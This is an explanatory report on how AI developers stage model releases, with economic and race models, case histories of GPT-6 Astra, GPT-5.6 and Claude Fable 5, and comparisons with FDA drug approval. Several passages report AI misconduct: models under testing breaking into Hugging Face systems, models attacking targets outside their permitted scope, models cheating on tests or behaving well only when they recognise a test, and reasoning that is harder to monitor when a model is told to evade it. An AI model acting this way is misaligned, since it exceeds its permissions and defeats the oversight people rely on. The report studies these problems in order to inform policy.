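A developer that releases an AI model in stages has to decide how long to observe it with a small group of users. Suppose each week of delay costs the developer c. Releasing without observation would cause an expected loss of K to everyone affected, of which the developer bears a share s. Observation finds and fixes problems at a rate λ, so after t weeks the expected loss has fallen to K·exp(−λt). The developer wants to minimize:

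c·t + s·K·exp(−λt)

Another week is worth its cost as long as it reduces the developer's expected loss by more than c. The two are equal when λsK·exp(−λt) = c, so the best observation period is:

t* = ln(λsK/c)/λ

If λsK is less than c, the developer does best to release immediately. The table uses K = $1 billion and λ = 0.1, so each week removes a little under 10% of the remaining expected loss.

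| Weekly cost of delay (c) | Share of the loss borne (s) | Weeks of observation | Expected loss remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 20% | 30 | $50 million |
| $3 million | 20% | 19 | $150 million |
| $3 million | 60% | 30 | $50 million |
| $20 million | 20% | 0 | $1 billion |
| $1 million | 100% | 46 | $10 million |

Tripling the cost of delay shortens the delay by (ln 3)/0.1, or about 11 weeks, and triples the loss that remains. A rival can easily triple that cost by releasing a similar model, because the developer's customers may leave. Making the developer bear three times as much of the loss exactly cancels the effect.

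From society's point of view, a developer under competition uses the wrong weekly cost of waiting (c) as well as the wrong share of the harm (s). When customers switch to a rival, the developer loses revenue, but the customers still get a model and the rival gains the sales. If only $1 million of a $3 million weekly cost is a real loss to society, the best observation period is 46 weeks, while a developer that bears 20% of the harm chooses 19 weeks.

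Better monitoring helps both sides. If the developer in the first row doubled λ to 0.2, it would observe for 18 weeks instead of 30 and leave an expected loss of $25 million instead of $50 million.

The formula underestimates harms that appear only in wide use. If these make up half of K, no amount of watching a small group will remove that $500 million. They also make observation less valuable, so the developer in the first row would stop watching 7 weeks sooner.

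A developer may also believe that its model is safer than it is. If it bears the whole loss but thinks K is $100 million instead of $1 billion, it will observe for 23 weeks instead of 46. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are more optimistic than the public and show that taxes on harm do not solve the problem, because the right tax depends on what the developer believes, which the regulator cannot see. In their analysis, the regulator does best by deciding directly whether to allow release or require a test on a limited number of users. If it requires a test, it uses the results to decide whether to allow wider release or withdraw the model.

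### When every developer is in a hurry

The observation formula treats c, the loss from delay, as fixed, but one developer's early release raises it for the others, giving them reason to release earlier too. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this kind of feedback in a race to build the first powerful AI.

In their model, n teams each have a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other.

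Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth e times the chance that the AI is safe. But if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n, it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when:

safety = μ/(e·n)

If this is 1 or more, the teams take every precaution. The table shows the chance of disaster for μ = 1, calculated from the formulas for this case and for two others in which teams know more.

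| Teams | Dislike of losing (e) | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Nobody knows the right value of μ, so the percentages are useful for comparing cases, not as forecasts. In these examples, disaster is more likely when there are more teams or when teams dislike losing more. Teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes only the precautions it can without losing its lead, so it takes few when the runner-up is close.

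In the observation formula, a developer stops observing early partly because other people bear most of the loss. In the race model, teams still skimp on safety even though, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, a disaster leaves every team with nothing. So making developers pay for harm may not be enough if they also care a great deal about coming first.

Other models differ in who suffers from unsafe development. In *To regulate or not* (2019), careful developers spend more and move more slowly, but the risk falls only on those who skip precautions. The model therefore fits a product failure that ruins one company better than a disaster that harms everyone. Its results depend on whether the race is short or long.

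*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that fear of coming second can make developers deploy early, however large a catastrophe they would all suffer. The observation formula suggests one reason. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a rival will cause the same loss whatever a developer does. Only a tenth of K then depends on that developer's own decision, and in the first row of the table its observation period falls from 30 weeks to 7. If every developer reasons this way, they all help create the danger that each assumes it can't prevent.

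### Whether developers can slow down together

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once, so no team can respond if a rival slows down. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each of two firms keeps advancing a technology until it decides to stop for good. Advancing raises a firm's profits and lowers its rival's, but the more advanced firm's progress, and only that firm's, also raises the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits.

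If each firm can see at once that the other has stopped, the race has a limit. Once the risk of advancing exceeds the extra profit, even against a rival that is standing still, a firm that stops can expect the other to follow. In one of their examples, this happens no later than:

ln[(b + g/2)/h]/k

Here b is how fast a firm's own prize grows as it advances, g is how strongly a technical lead increases its market share, h is the initial rate of disaster, and k is how fast that rate rises. With b = 0.3, h = 0.2 and k = 0.4, the firms stop at 1.0 units of technology if a lead brings no extra market share (g = 0). If g = 1, the more advanced firm stops somewhere between 1.9 and 3.5, so rivalry still makes the outcome more dangerous, even though it doesn't keep the firms from stopping.

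Both firms may race until a disaster occurs if they expect a long enough delay before a rival notices that one of them has stopped. The firm that stops first loses ground during that delay, and the danger keeps growing. Fudenberg and Koh find that the race always ends in disaster if each firm thinks it sufficiently likely that its rival will never stop.

Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing rivals' capabilities made a race more dangerous, but Fudenberg and Koh find that knowing whether rivals have stopped usually makes it safer. The exception is at middling levels of trust, where learning this sooner can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

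The two kinds of model also make different assumptions about what developers want. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that AI development is like this, arguing that advocates of racing overestimate its rewards and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm facing a high enough risk prefers to stop if its rival does. They quote the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who said in January 2026 that they would favor a pause if every competitor joined it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

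The danger in this model comes from developing the technology, so stopping means pausing development rather than testing longer before release. Longer testing may be even harder to coordinate, because competitors learn about a release the day it happens but may not be able to tell whether a developer is holding back a finished AI model for further observation or hasn't finished it yet.

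## How AI developers stage releases and how long the stages last

AI developers in the United States largely decide for themselves how long to observe a new model before they release it more widely, and they publish little about it. Outsiders have learned about it from company announcements, testers who have talked to reporters, and a few cases in 2026 in which the government intervened.

### GPT-2, released over nine months

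In 2019, OpenAI used a staged release for GPT-2, a model that could write several plausible paragraphs on almost any subject. The company worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so in February it published only the smallest version. Two larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November. Between releases, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse and worked with outside researchers studying the model. In November it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

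OpenAI released the model as a file that anyone could download and keep. If it had discovered a serious problem in June, it could have held back the larger versions but could not have recalled the ones people already had. Competition also limited what the wait could achieve, since two outside researchers released their own replica of the full-size model in August, before OpenAI had published the original.

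The leading US developers now mostly keep their models on computers that they or their cloud partners control, and customers use the models over the internet. This lets a developer choose who gets access, monitor how they use the model and withdraw it. At each stage, the developer gives the same model to more people or switches on more of its abilities, rather than publishing a bigger version.

### The stages a model passes through now

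An AI model starts in internal use, when the developer's staff test it and put it to work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was still at this stage on August 7, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The company expanded its safety tests and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

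AI models can cause harm before anyone outside the company has access to them. In July 2026, OpenAI models that were undergoing safety tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, later confirmed three such incidents of its own. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, argued that outside testers should examine models during training, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. He considers a review just before public release too late, because a badly behaved model could already have caused damage inside the company.

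Next, developers usually give early access to outside testers, including private evaluators and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026), adding to its existing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had conducted 40 evaluations with a staff of about 30 (Federal News Network, *WH 'studying' AI security executive order*).

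On September 3, OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of organizations, including customers of Daybreak, its cybersecurity program. By September 8, the model was generally available to Amazon's cloud customers, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Those five days were partly for observation, but Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that OpenAI also needed time to add computing capacity because Astra is so large.

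OpenAI staged what Astra could do as well as who could use it. The general version refuses advanced hacking tasks, such as proving that a flaw can be exploited. OpenAI planned to let a group of testers use Astra for that kind of work first, then extend that access to more defenders through Daybreak.

A limited release to trusted partners can reveal bugs and accidents, but it is a poor way to learn about deliberate misuse. Developers choose partners who are unlikely to attack anyone, so even after watching them for a year, developers would learn little about what criminals will try. The stage is better justified by the head start it gives defenders. A bank or software company can use the model to find and repair flaws in its own software before attackers get a similar tool. A few days is very little time to do this, since the bank has to install the repair as well as find the flaw.

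The last stage, monitoring, continues for as long as people use the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes automated systems that check the model's reasoning and actions and stop activity that looks unauthorized. These checks work less well if the model reveals less in its written reasoning. In tests where the models were told to evade monitoring, OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6. The company said Astra still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning it needed for complex tasks.

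Monitoring also requires records. Anthropic keeps customers' data from its Fable 5 model for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to get around the safeguards, and says this policy has hurt it somewhat with customers. OpenAI offers Astra to some business customers with no data retention, and is testing a way to monitor safety while protecting their privacy.

### How much time testers get

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, but "just days" with the later model o3. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that sources told the newspaper OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

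One of the newspaper's sources said testers discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only two months into their work, Windows Central reported. A one-week test would have missed them unless the testers had known where to look.

OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This reply is partly convincing, because when a test consists of millions of separate attempts to defeat a safeguard, a company can run them side by side and lose nothing by finishing quickly. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI said it had used 700,000 hours of chip time attacking GPT-5.6 to find weaknesses, which would take less than three days on 10,000 chips.

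Automation helps less when people need time to work out what to test. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible hacking task and checks whether it attacks anything outside its permitted targets. With the released product's safeguards switched off, GPT-5.6 attacked other targets in 48% of cases and Astra in none. The test did not exist when GPT-5.6 went to its first partners in June. Astra's result is encouraging, but by the rule of three, even 300 trials without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 1 in 100.

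The Financial Times report also raised two complaints about which models OpenAI was testing. The company had promised to give models extra training on dangerous subjects to find out how much help a determined user could get from them, but it had done this only with older, less capable models. It had also tested "checkpoints", which are versions of a model still in development. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that there was no standard requirement for the extra training.

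The time testers get before a release has varied. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, got access to an early version of GPT-4.5 one week before its release in 2025, and to GPT-5 four weeks before its release later that year. But in July 2026 some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Most of them spoke anonymously, and Axios quoted no developer in reply, so it is hard to know how common this is.

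Testers have other complaints that help explain why a short testing period is a bigger problem than it used to be. They often share a single connection to the model with a usage cap, so they can't make up for lost days by running more tests at once. Harder tests are also expensive. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates models, said a realistic hacking test would need unpublished security flaws, which sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each. According to Canal, one developer dismissed the problem by saying its model could find new flaws on the open internet.

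Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, pointed out that models increasingly cheat on tests and recognize when someone is testing them. More days alone would not fix that. Chan said deadlines are short and access is limited because developers let testers in voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side". A tester who complains publicly about getting only three days might not be invited back.

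Late changes to a model can also leave no time to check it again. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards before release and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. But the UK's AISI, which had spent weeks on earlier versions, could not verify that the safeguards worked in the version released to the public, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

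### Claude Fable 5, withdrawn after three days

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give its new model, Mythos Preview, only to a small number of partner organizations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On June 9, Anthropic released two successors built on the same underlying model. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to trusted partners for defensive work and released Claude Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, to the public.

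Anthropic had prepared for the launch by doubling the number of staff working on the safeguards. In the weeks beforehand, its teams, the US government, AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat the safeguards. Nobody found a general way to do so, although Anthropic warned that someone probably would eventually.

On June 12, the government imposed export controls on both models after it learned that someone had reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Quartz reported that the company had about 90 minutes' notice.

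In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and gave users nothing they couldn't already get from other public models. It argued that recalling models for such flaws would prevent any developer from releasing one, because nobody knows how to make safeguards perfect. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

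Anthropic had an interest in calling the problem small, and the government did not detail its security concern in its letter. But the company's later actions fit its account fairly well. It trained another safeguard that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless requests. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government let some US organizations resume using Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days offline.

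The recall took effect within hours, far faster than any of the contested drug withdrawals. It was also crude. Congress designed export controls to keep goods and technology from foreigners, but this order, though aimed at foreigners, also cut off Americans. Nobody had decided in advance how serious a flaw had to be before the government would act, or what Anthropic had to do before it could offer the model again.

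Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale for such flaws with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The companies and the government might still disagree about a particular case, but they would be using the same criteria.

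### GPT-5.6 and the request from Washington

Two weeks after the Fable 5 order, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 before its release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reported that no US administration had previously made such a request before a model's release. A source told Axios that officials were concerned because the model's abilities were close to those of Mythos.

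OpenAI agreed to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave the model to about 20 partners on June 26, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI sent names to officials, who gave feedback, and it expected to add more customers the following week. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also planned to have human testers attack the model for two more weeks before the wider launch.

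While the partners used the model, CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The general release came on July 9.

| Model | First release | General release | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019, smallest version only | November 2019, full version | Almost 9 months |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 9, 2026 | June 9, 2026 | None |
| GPT-5.6 | June 26, 2026, to about 20 partners | July 9, 2026 | 13 days |
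| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026, to a limited set of organizations | September 8, 2026, through Amazon | 5 days |

The table leaves out testing before the first release, and the zero for Fable 5 is a little misleading because partners had been using Mythos Preview for about two months. OpenAI had also delayed Astra's launch for an undisclosed period to add safeguards. There are too few cases to treat the shorter wait for Astra as a trend, but for these recent models, the time between access for the first outside customers and access for everyone else was days rather than months.

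OpenAI and the government describe the GPT-5.6 case differently. OpenAI said it acted at the government's request and did not want such a process to become the "long-term default". A source told Axios that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. When news outlets reported that OpenAI had received a green light, a White House official said, "No such permission is required or granted," according to Axios' *Scoop*.

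Legally, the official seems to have been right. But the government had just forced a competitor's best models off the market, so OpenAI had good reason not to treat the request as purely voluntary. Fear of a similar order can't be the whole explanation, though, because a source said OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials since before the Fable 5 order. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result an "informal" licensing system without consistent rules. A company treated unfairly under such a system has no official decision to appeal.

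### The June 2 executive order

In May, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, had said the administration was considering something much stricter, an order under which developers would release risky models only after "they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug".

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order President Trump signed on June 2, tells agencies to create classified tests of models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which officials help choose. The order states that it does not authorize any mandatory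 license or approval for releasing a model.

An earlier draft of the order allowed up to 90 days. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* reported that Trump called off a planned signing in May because he worried that the order would weaken the US lead over China. Some industry officials had wanted only 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

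The order's 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, though news coverage often described them as a review before public release. A model could therefore spend 30 days with the government and then more time with partners before the public gets it. But 30 days is a maximum, and the order sets no minimum for either stage, so a developer could comply by giving officials a model for two days. FDA's two-month rule for COVID-19 vaccines, by contrast, set the minimum follow-up that a company could submit.

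The order also would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but gave excellent advice on building a biological weapon, because the order's tests measure only hacking ability.

Agencies had until August 1 to design the White House framework for testing AI models. On August 4, officials went over it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, according to three sources cited in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calling the decision "baffling". The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

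The order requires the government to classify the tests, with good reason. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to do well or badly on them, and the answers could help attackers. Those reasons don't apply to the framework's rules about who must be told what, how long a review lasts and who qualifies as a trusted partner, and the order doesn't require the government to keep the framework secret.

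Secrecy also favors the companies that were included in the preview. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that developers of open-source models, which anyone can download, were largely left out. A small developer that has never seen the rules can't plan a release around them. A coalition from the left and right has asked the White House to publish the document.

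In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* criticized the order for letting the NSA both set the threshold for covered models and decide which models meet it. It proposed that government-funded research centers, which don't depend on AI companies for money, assess the standards, and that the government publish its criteria for trusted partners. This would take extra time and staff, but the centers already have secure facilities and people who know the subject.

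OpenAI submitted Astra for review under the framework before the September release. When reporters asked how the review worked, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it had been "a very good partnership" but declined to describe the process. Outsiders therefore know that officials examined the model, but not how long they had it or what would have counted as a failure.

### What safety policies say about rivals

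Developers also write their own rules for when a model is too dangerous to release, and several of these rules make an exception for competition. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, so that it could consider releasing a model that posed a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. It had previously said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium risk". Under the 2025 policy, OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce that it was adjusting its requirements, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

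Anthropic's 2024 policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of ability without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the risk publicly and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026, it went further and dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards were inadequate, arguing that if it paused, the least careful developers would set the pace. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework included a broader reservation that whether it adopted its own planned protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

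OpenAI defended its release of Astra, its first model to reach the Critical level for hacking, by pointing to the safeguards it had added. It did not need its exception to release the model. But such exceptions still matter, because a company that knows it can relax its rules later has less reason to spend money on meeting them now.

The argument for such exceptions is that a second dangerous model adds little harm, because criminals who can already get a rival's unprotected model gain little from another that is no better. This is reasonable for misuse if the two models really are similar, but it doesn't work for accidents. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the damage would have been the same whether or not a competitor had released something equally capable.

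The company that wants to release a model is also the one that judges whether a rival's model is similar, usually in a hurry and with less knowledge of the rival's safeguards than of its own. If it concludes too quickly that the rival has lowered the standard, other developers can cite its release to justify their own, which is the feedback described in the race models.

The total risk can grow even when developers compare each new model honestly with existing ones. Suppose each new model is 10% more useful to attackers than the best one already available, and every developer considers that acceptable. After ten releases, attackers have a tool about 2.6 times as useful as the one they started with, although no developer approved an increase that large.

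## Which lessons from drug approval apply to AI releases

Before settling on a voluntary review, the White House considered requiring AI developers to prove that risky models were safe, as drug companies must. In 2023, Sam Altman had already proposed to the Senate an agency that would license the most capable AI systems and could revoke their licenses, according to AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024).

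In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) use the term "approval regulation" for a system in which a regulator makes a company test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may release it. A company that can't sell without good results will test more than it otherwise would, and will use the regulator's methods. It also has a reason to behave well, because it will need approval for its next product. The June 2026 executive order provides for tests of AI models but doesn't let officials block a release.

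### Test scores as surrogate endpoints

A developer must decide whether to release a model before anyone can see whether criminals will misuse it, so it relies on earlier measurements, such as how often the model refuses dangerous requests. These scores resemble surrogate endpoints and can fail in the same way. If a developer trains a model on questions like those in the test, the score may improve while the model's behavior in use hardly changes. The heart drugs in the CAST trial likewise suppressed extra heartbeats without helping patients live longer.

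If developers published test scores for enough models, along with how often those models fail in use, researchers could check how well the scores predict common failures, such as wrong medical answers. Drug researchers validate surrogate endpoints in a similar way, by comparing them with patient outcomes across many trials. AI researchers can't yet do this for catastrophes, because there are no outcomes to compare with the scores. Carpenter and Ezell think the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk is perhaps the biggest obstacle to approval regulation for AI.

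AI tests differ from medicine's surrogate endpoints when a model can recognize a test. A tumor is the same size whether or not anyone scans it, but Carpenter and Ezell warn that training may teach an advanced model to behave well in tests and differently in use. If a model always behaves well when it recognizes a test, only the tests it doesn't recognize can show how it behaves in use.

| Share of tests the model recognizes | Informative tests | Chance of seeing at least one failure | Highest failure rate compatible with no failures |
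|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 95% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1,500 | 78% | 1 in 500 |
| 95% | 150 | 14% | 1 in 50 |

The last column applies the rule of three. The testers would not know which row described their situation, so after 3,000 clean results they might report a limit of 1 in 1,000 when the evidence supported only 1 in 50.

Drug researchers have a milder version of this problem. Patients who know they are getting the drug may report feeling better, so researchers hide who gets it. AI testers could similarly try to make tests hard for a model to distinguish from real use, for instance by using tasks copied from real work. Carpenter and Ezell also suggest studying a model's internal workings, though in 2024 it was unclear how much this could reveal about large models.

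### Monitoring after release as a confirmatory trial

Developers can learn from use much faster than drug companies can. Six cases of the clotting disorder had been identified after about six weeks and 6.8 million doses of the Janssen vaccine. If an AI model causes serious harm in one of every million conversations and has 10 million conversations a day, about ten cases will occur on the first day.

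Someone still has to find the harmful conversations. Suppose about 10 of a model's 10 million daily conversations are harmful. An automated check that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others will produce about 9 real cases and 10,000 false alarms a day. Some harms also take time to appear, however many people use the model. For example, an attacker may not exploit a flaw in AI-written code until the following year.

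Developers can also run a controlled comparison more easily than drug companies can, by giving a new model to a random half of their users and leaving the rest on the old one. Within days, they could learn whether programmers finish more of their work with the new model. AI Now argues that regulators should ask for this kind of evidence, because they can't weigh an AI system's risks against its benefits if nobody has measured the benefits.

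Comparing randomly assigned groups is much less useful for detecting harms that spread beyond the user. If one person uses the new model to write a computer worm, the worm may damage users in both groups equally, and the comparison will show no difference. Drug trials rarely have this problem, because most drugs harm only the people who take them.

A drug stays the same throughout its trial, but developers keep changing their AI models, so months of good results may not apply to a version released yesterday. Companies may also fail to do the follow-up they promised. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that FDA approved in 2008, which found that after five years companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments for further research and had submitted results for another 8. US government agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and AI developers have far less supervision than either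 banks or drug companies.

### Recall as withdrawal

A developer that keeps a model on its own computers can recall it within hours, much faster than FDA can withdraw a drug. It loses this advantage if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy.

The release-or-wait inequality shows how much the ability to recall a model matters. Suppose a safe model would do as much good each year as an unsafe one would do harm, and it takes six months to find out whether a model is safe, whether or not people are using it. If the developer can recall the model within a day, early release does more good than harm on average when the chance that the model is safe is above about 50%. If people would keep using published copies for five years after the model is found to be unsafe, that chance has to be above about 92%.

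This example leaves out some benefits of publishing a model's weights, which lets outside researchers study the model and small companies adapt it. But the developer can't see how people use copies on their own computers, so it can't report most incidents. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI's incident-reporting proposals would therefore miss these models.

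The closest medical comparison to releasing a model's weights is a gene therapy such as Elevidys, but the therapy remains only in the patients who received it. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them and pass them on.

### Carpenter and Ezell's objections

The FDA approves a particular molecule, and every patient gets the same one, so researchers can combine results from thousands of people. AI models are harder to define as products because a customer can train one further or connect it to software that lets it take actions, and either change may create new risks. A regulator that reviewed every change would have an impossible workload, but one that reviewed only new models from the original developers could miss a dangerous modification by someone else.

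Carpenter and Ezell also doubt that regulators can put probabilities on AI's most serious harms. Drug reviewers know many of the common dangers, such as liver damage, and have decades of data on them. AI may pose dangers nobody has imagined. Financial regulators had a similar problem before the 2008 crisis, when their stress tests of financial institutions did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. But Carpenter and Ezell don't conclude that regulators should impose the strictest rules whenever someone can imagine a disaster.

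One of the best arguments for early access to drugs is that a dying patient can accept an unknown risk on their own behalf. The possibility that harm will spread also weakens this argument when it is applied to AI, because the user of a model can't accept the risk of a cyberattack for everyone else. The harm can cross borders too, so a country with strict rules remains exposed to models from countries without them.

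Finally, a failed drug endangers no one if the company doesn't release it. But someone could steal an unreleased AI model, or the model could do damage during tests, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, so a regulator that acts only at release may be too late.

Carpenter and Ezell still think approval regulation may become workable for AI. Training a leading model takes so much computing power that outsiders can probably detect it, and the high cost may limit the number of developers. Drug regulation also took most of a century to develop. The 1906 law let the government act against drugs only after they were on sale, and Congress added review before sale in 1938, after better science and a disaster had shown the need for it. Regulators could learn what to measure in AI by starting with lighter rules, such as reporting requirements. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that a catastrophe might come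 before regulators had learned enough.

Learning from lighter rules also requires sharing the results. Shortly after the June 2026 executive order, officials reportedly told CAISI, the government's AI testing center, to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

### The case for approval before release

In 1937, a company sold a liquid form of an antibacterial drug after testing its flavor, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity, and more than 100 people died. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes a detailed approval process for AI, compares today's AI developers to drug companies before that disaster because AI developers also decide for themselves what to test.

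The process would apply to models whose training uses more than a set amount of computing power. It has four steps:

- Before training, the developer describes the model, predicts its abilities and shows that it can prevent theft. The regulator decides whether training may begin.
- During training, the regulator lists what the model must satisfy before release, and the developer plans an experiment for each requirement.
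- After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
- If the model passes, the regulator issues a "deployment card" that sets out how the developer may release it and what safety measures must continue.

The regulator could also order a recall. This process would address the risk of theft before release, but its second step depends on the regulator being able to write a complete list of requirements. *Certified Safe* lists this among the main difficulties, along with designing reliable experiments and detecting developers that secretly use a model before approval.

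AI Now argues that FDA's methods fit particular applications, such as a tool for screening job applicants, better than the general models those applications are built on. Regulators can ask whether a screening tool chooses suitable people and treats applicants fairly, but a general model has too many uses for anyone to list the possible harms in advance. For general models, AI Now suggests looking to financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system. It takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency.

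AI Now's strongest argument for acting before release is that regulators have the most power at that point. Once a product is on sale, the company has revenue to protect and customers who want to keep it, as FDA found with Makena. AI Now also points out that doctors and insurers provide a second check on drugs. Hospitals and Medicare limited the use of aducanumab after FDA approved it. Few people have a comparable duty to protect those affected by an AI model.

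### The case against a regulator, and against an informal one

The R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* (2023) argues that no agency could have the expertise to regulate AI across the whole economy. Judging an AI system for transportation takes different knowledge from judging one for music. Existing agencies already have much of that knowledge, and some can recall unsafe products.

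This is a good argument against making one agency approve every use of AI. It is weaker against an agency that handles only a few dangers, such as help with biological weapons, because a general-purpose model can pose those dangers whatever industry its customers are in.

R Street also objects that developers update AI systems weekly or even daily, so some reviews would be obsolete before anyone finished them. A regulator could avoid much of this problem by reviewing a model again only when its abilities increase or its safeguards weaken substantially. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) includes a similar test for when a developer must publish a new safety document. Small updates could still add up to a large change, so the regulator would have to compare each version with the last one it reviewed.

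The drug record gives more support to R Street's warning that companies will capture their regulator. FDA and Biogen wrote a joint briefing document for aducanumab, and companies' fees pay for much of FDA's reviewing. AI regulators may depend on companies even more. Khan notes that OpenAI wants CAISI to work with the companies whose models it will evaluate to develop ways of measuring dangerous abilities.

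The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in 2026 that the White House's informal review was worse than FDA-style approval, which it also considers deeply flawed. A regulator with powers defined by law would have to follow known standards, give public reasons and let companies appeal. Anthropic instead faced unexpected export controls and had to negotiate privately to bring back Fable 5. Cato wants Congress to pass a law that covers only significant risks and limits what officials can do about them.

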